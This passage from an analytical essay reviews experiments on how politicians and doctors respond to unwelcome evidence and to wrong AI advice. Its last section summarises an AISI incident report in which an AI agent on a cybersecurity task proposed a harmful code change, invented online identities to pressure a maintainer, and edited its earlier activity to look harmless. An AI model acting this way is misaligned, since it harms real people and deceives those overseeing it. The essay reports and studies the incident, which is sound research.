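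Officials with more real-world experience of this kind of assessment were more sensitive to impact, but the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* found that self-reported experience with evaluation made no difference. Practice at the particular task may protect people better than general familiarity with research.

### When the evidence is unwelcome

Danish politicians disagree about whether private companies should provide public services. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) used this dispute to study how 954 city councillors read data that contradicted their views.

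Each councillor saw a small table of invented figures. In one version, 107 parents were satisfied with one school and 32 were dissatisfied, while at the other school 47 were satisfied and 9 were dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84 percent of parents satisfied compared with 77 percent, but the first had more satisfied parents in total. When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of the councillors picked the right one. When they were labelled "public" and "private", the answers depended on the councillors' politics. Among councillors whose views the figures supported most, 84 to 98 percent read them correctly, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views they contradicted most. These ranges cover the school test and a similar test on road maintenance. One of the four comparisons wasn't statistically significant.

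Members of the public showed a similar bias, and the difference between them and the councillors wasn't significant. The councillors weren't noticeably better at reading the figures, even though they make decisions about these services as part of their job.

Another of the experiments varied the amount of evidence, which bears directly on the idea that a long list of claims wears down resistance. Councillors saw one, three or five comparisons of public and private rehabilitation centres, all pointing to the same winner. The table shows the likelihood of a correct answer, calculated from the published regression, for councillors at the two ends of the attitude scale:

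| Better provider | Councillors who most favour | One comparison | Five comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private services | 77% | 92% |
| Private | Public services | 50% | 42% |
| Public | Public services | 85% | 93% |
| Public | Private services | 46% | 36% |

More evidence made the conclusion clearer to councillors who liked it, but not to those who didn't. The drops among opponents could easily be due to chance, and the gap between the two sides grew significantly only when the private provider did better. Baekgaard and colleagues had predicted that a large amount of consistent evidence would narrow the gap, but there is no sign of that here.

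The result seems to conflict with the Brazilian experiment, where officials on average showed little sign of resisting results they didn't expect. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because early childhood programmes divide politicians less than privatisation does. The Brazilian officials also saw the size of the effect as a single number, while the Danish councillors had to work out percentages, which left room for error. A chatbot would work out the percentages for them, which should make the figures harder to misread, though a councillor could still object that parents' satisfaction is a poor measure of a school.

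Asking politicians to explain themselves doesn't help much either. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports an experiment in which Danish local politicians and members of the public had to justify their reading of policy information. This reduced bias among the public, but politicians resisted the effect. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that the job makes politicians this way, and not just that unusually opinionated people go into politics. If interest in politics were the cause, the most interested members of the public should have behaved like politicians, but the requirement helped them most.

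If they are right, tailored counterarguments may work less well on politicians. A politician regularly has to defend her position in public, so when an AI asks for her reasons and answers them, she may have another one ready. None of these experiments tested whether the non-judgmental manner of deep canvassing would work better on politicians.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

The experiments with officials used evidence that pointed to the right answer. Researchers have given doctors wrong advice to test whether experts reject false claims.

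An AI's suggestion can sway experts even without an argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

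The drop was about 40 percent smaller for experienced radiologists, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists followed the system because they trusted a source with a good record. Rapport and fluent writing played no part, and the system gave no reasons that they could check. They also believed that the system was there to help, and they might have been more careful with one that they knew was arguing for one side.

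Giving doctors reasons can help them spot a mistake, depending on the form the reasons take. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three randomly assigned formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The final column shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI when the AI was wrong:

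| Format | Average words | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Same wrong diagnosis as the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 | 5.0 pp (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 209 | 2.5 pp (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 12.2 pp (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning improved the radiologists' accuracy and made errors no harder to reject than a bare diagnosis did. The ranked lists were slightly longer than the reasoning and did much worse, so length alone can't explain the result. A radiologist can follow a chain of reasoning and find the faulty step. A ranked list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering them again.

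The comparison is slightly biased against the list format, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with lists, while its diagnosis was wrong in only four with step-by-step reasoning. The figures in the last column therefore come from different sets of cases, and some of the wrong answers may be mistakes that a radiologist would have made alone. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

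Other results are less encouraging about showing experts an AI's reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, then saw an AI's answer, and later its reasoning. When the AI's answer was biased, the doctors' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the problem. The doctors rated the biased answers less favourably, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to correct it. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise.

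### Citations that seem to fit

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors respond to an AI's answers when they can see its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw the answers of an AI that had searched medical texts, along with passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own.

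The AI helped overall. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor held firm 65 percent of the time. But this depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
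| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

So the doctors used the citations carefully, and this protected them almost completely when the sources clearly didn't fit, but they were still vulnerable when a wrong answer came with a passage that looked relevant. However, Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign how convincing the citations were. A doctor who was already wavering may have read a vague passage as support for the AI, so the citations may have caused less of the switching than the table suggests. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

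This matters for the prediction that fabricated claims do worst against someone who checks. The misleading citations from the dermatologists' AI were accidents. A persuader could deliberately choose passages that seem to support a false conclusion, and a quick look at the source might then reassure the expert instead of alerting her. Knowing the rest of the literature, or having time to read it, should protect her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also cites evidence that junior and non-specialist staff agree with an AI's errors more often than others do.

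These doctors saw the AI's answer and decided without arguing with it, so the experiments don't show whether an expert who objected would have been talked out of a correct diagnosis or would have exposed the error. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the studies it found don't directly test whether fluent, confident language makes people defer more to a machine. The experiment with the radiologists comes closest, but it varied the content of the explanation along with its length.

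### Pressure on someone who can say no

The experiments with officials and doctors did not test rapport, flattery, stories or moral reframing. However, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI used social pressure on an expert. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer over many steps, a difficult cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unrequested action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It then invented several online identities and used them to press one of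 the project's maintainers to accept the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The invented identities acted as a cue, making it look as if several people wanted the change without giving the maintainer any better reason to think the code was safe. The maintainer could ignore this apparent support because the code itself was open to inspection. Accepting the change also required a deliberate decision, so a maintainer with doubts could leave the code as it was. A minister choosing between two pension policies, by contrast, can't inspect their future effects and may have to decide by a deadline.

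The case fits the view that social tactics work poorly on an expert who can check the claims, but it is one refusal by one person. The agent was trying to solve a technical challenge and had not been told to persuade anyone, and AISI can't say how strongly the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI also cautions that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances and depended on people being alert.

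The agent's campaign lasted only a few days, and the invented people behind it had no history with the maintainer. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions built up the radiologists' trust. An assistant that had briefed a minister well for a year would have a much longer record.
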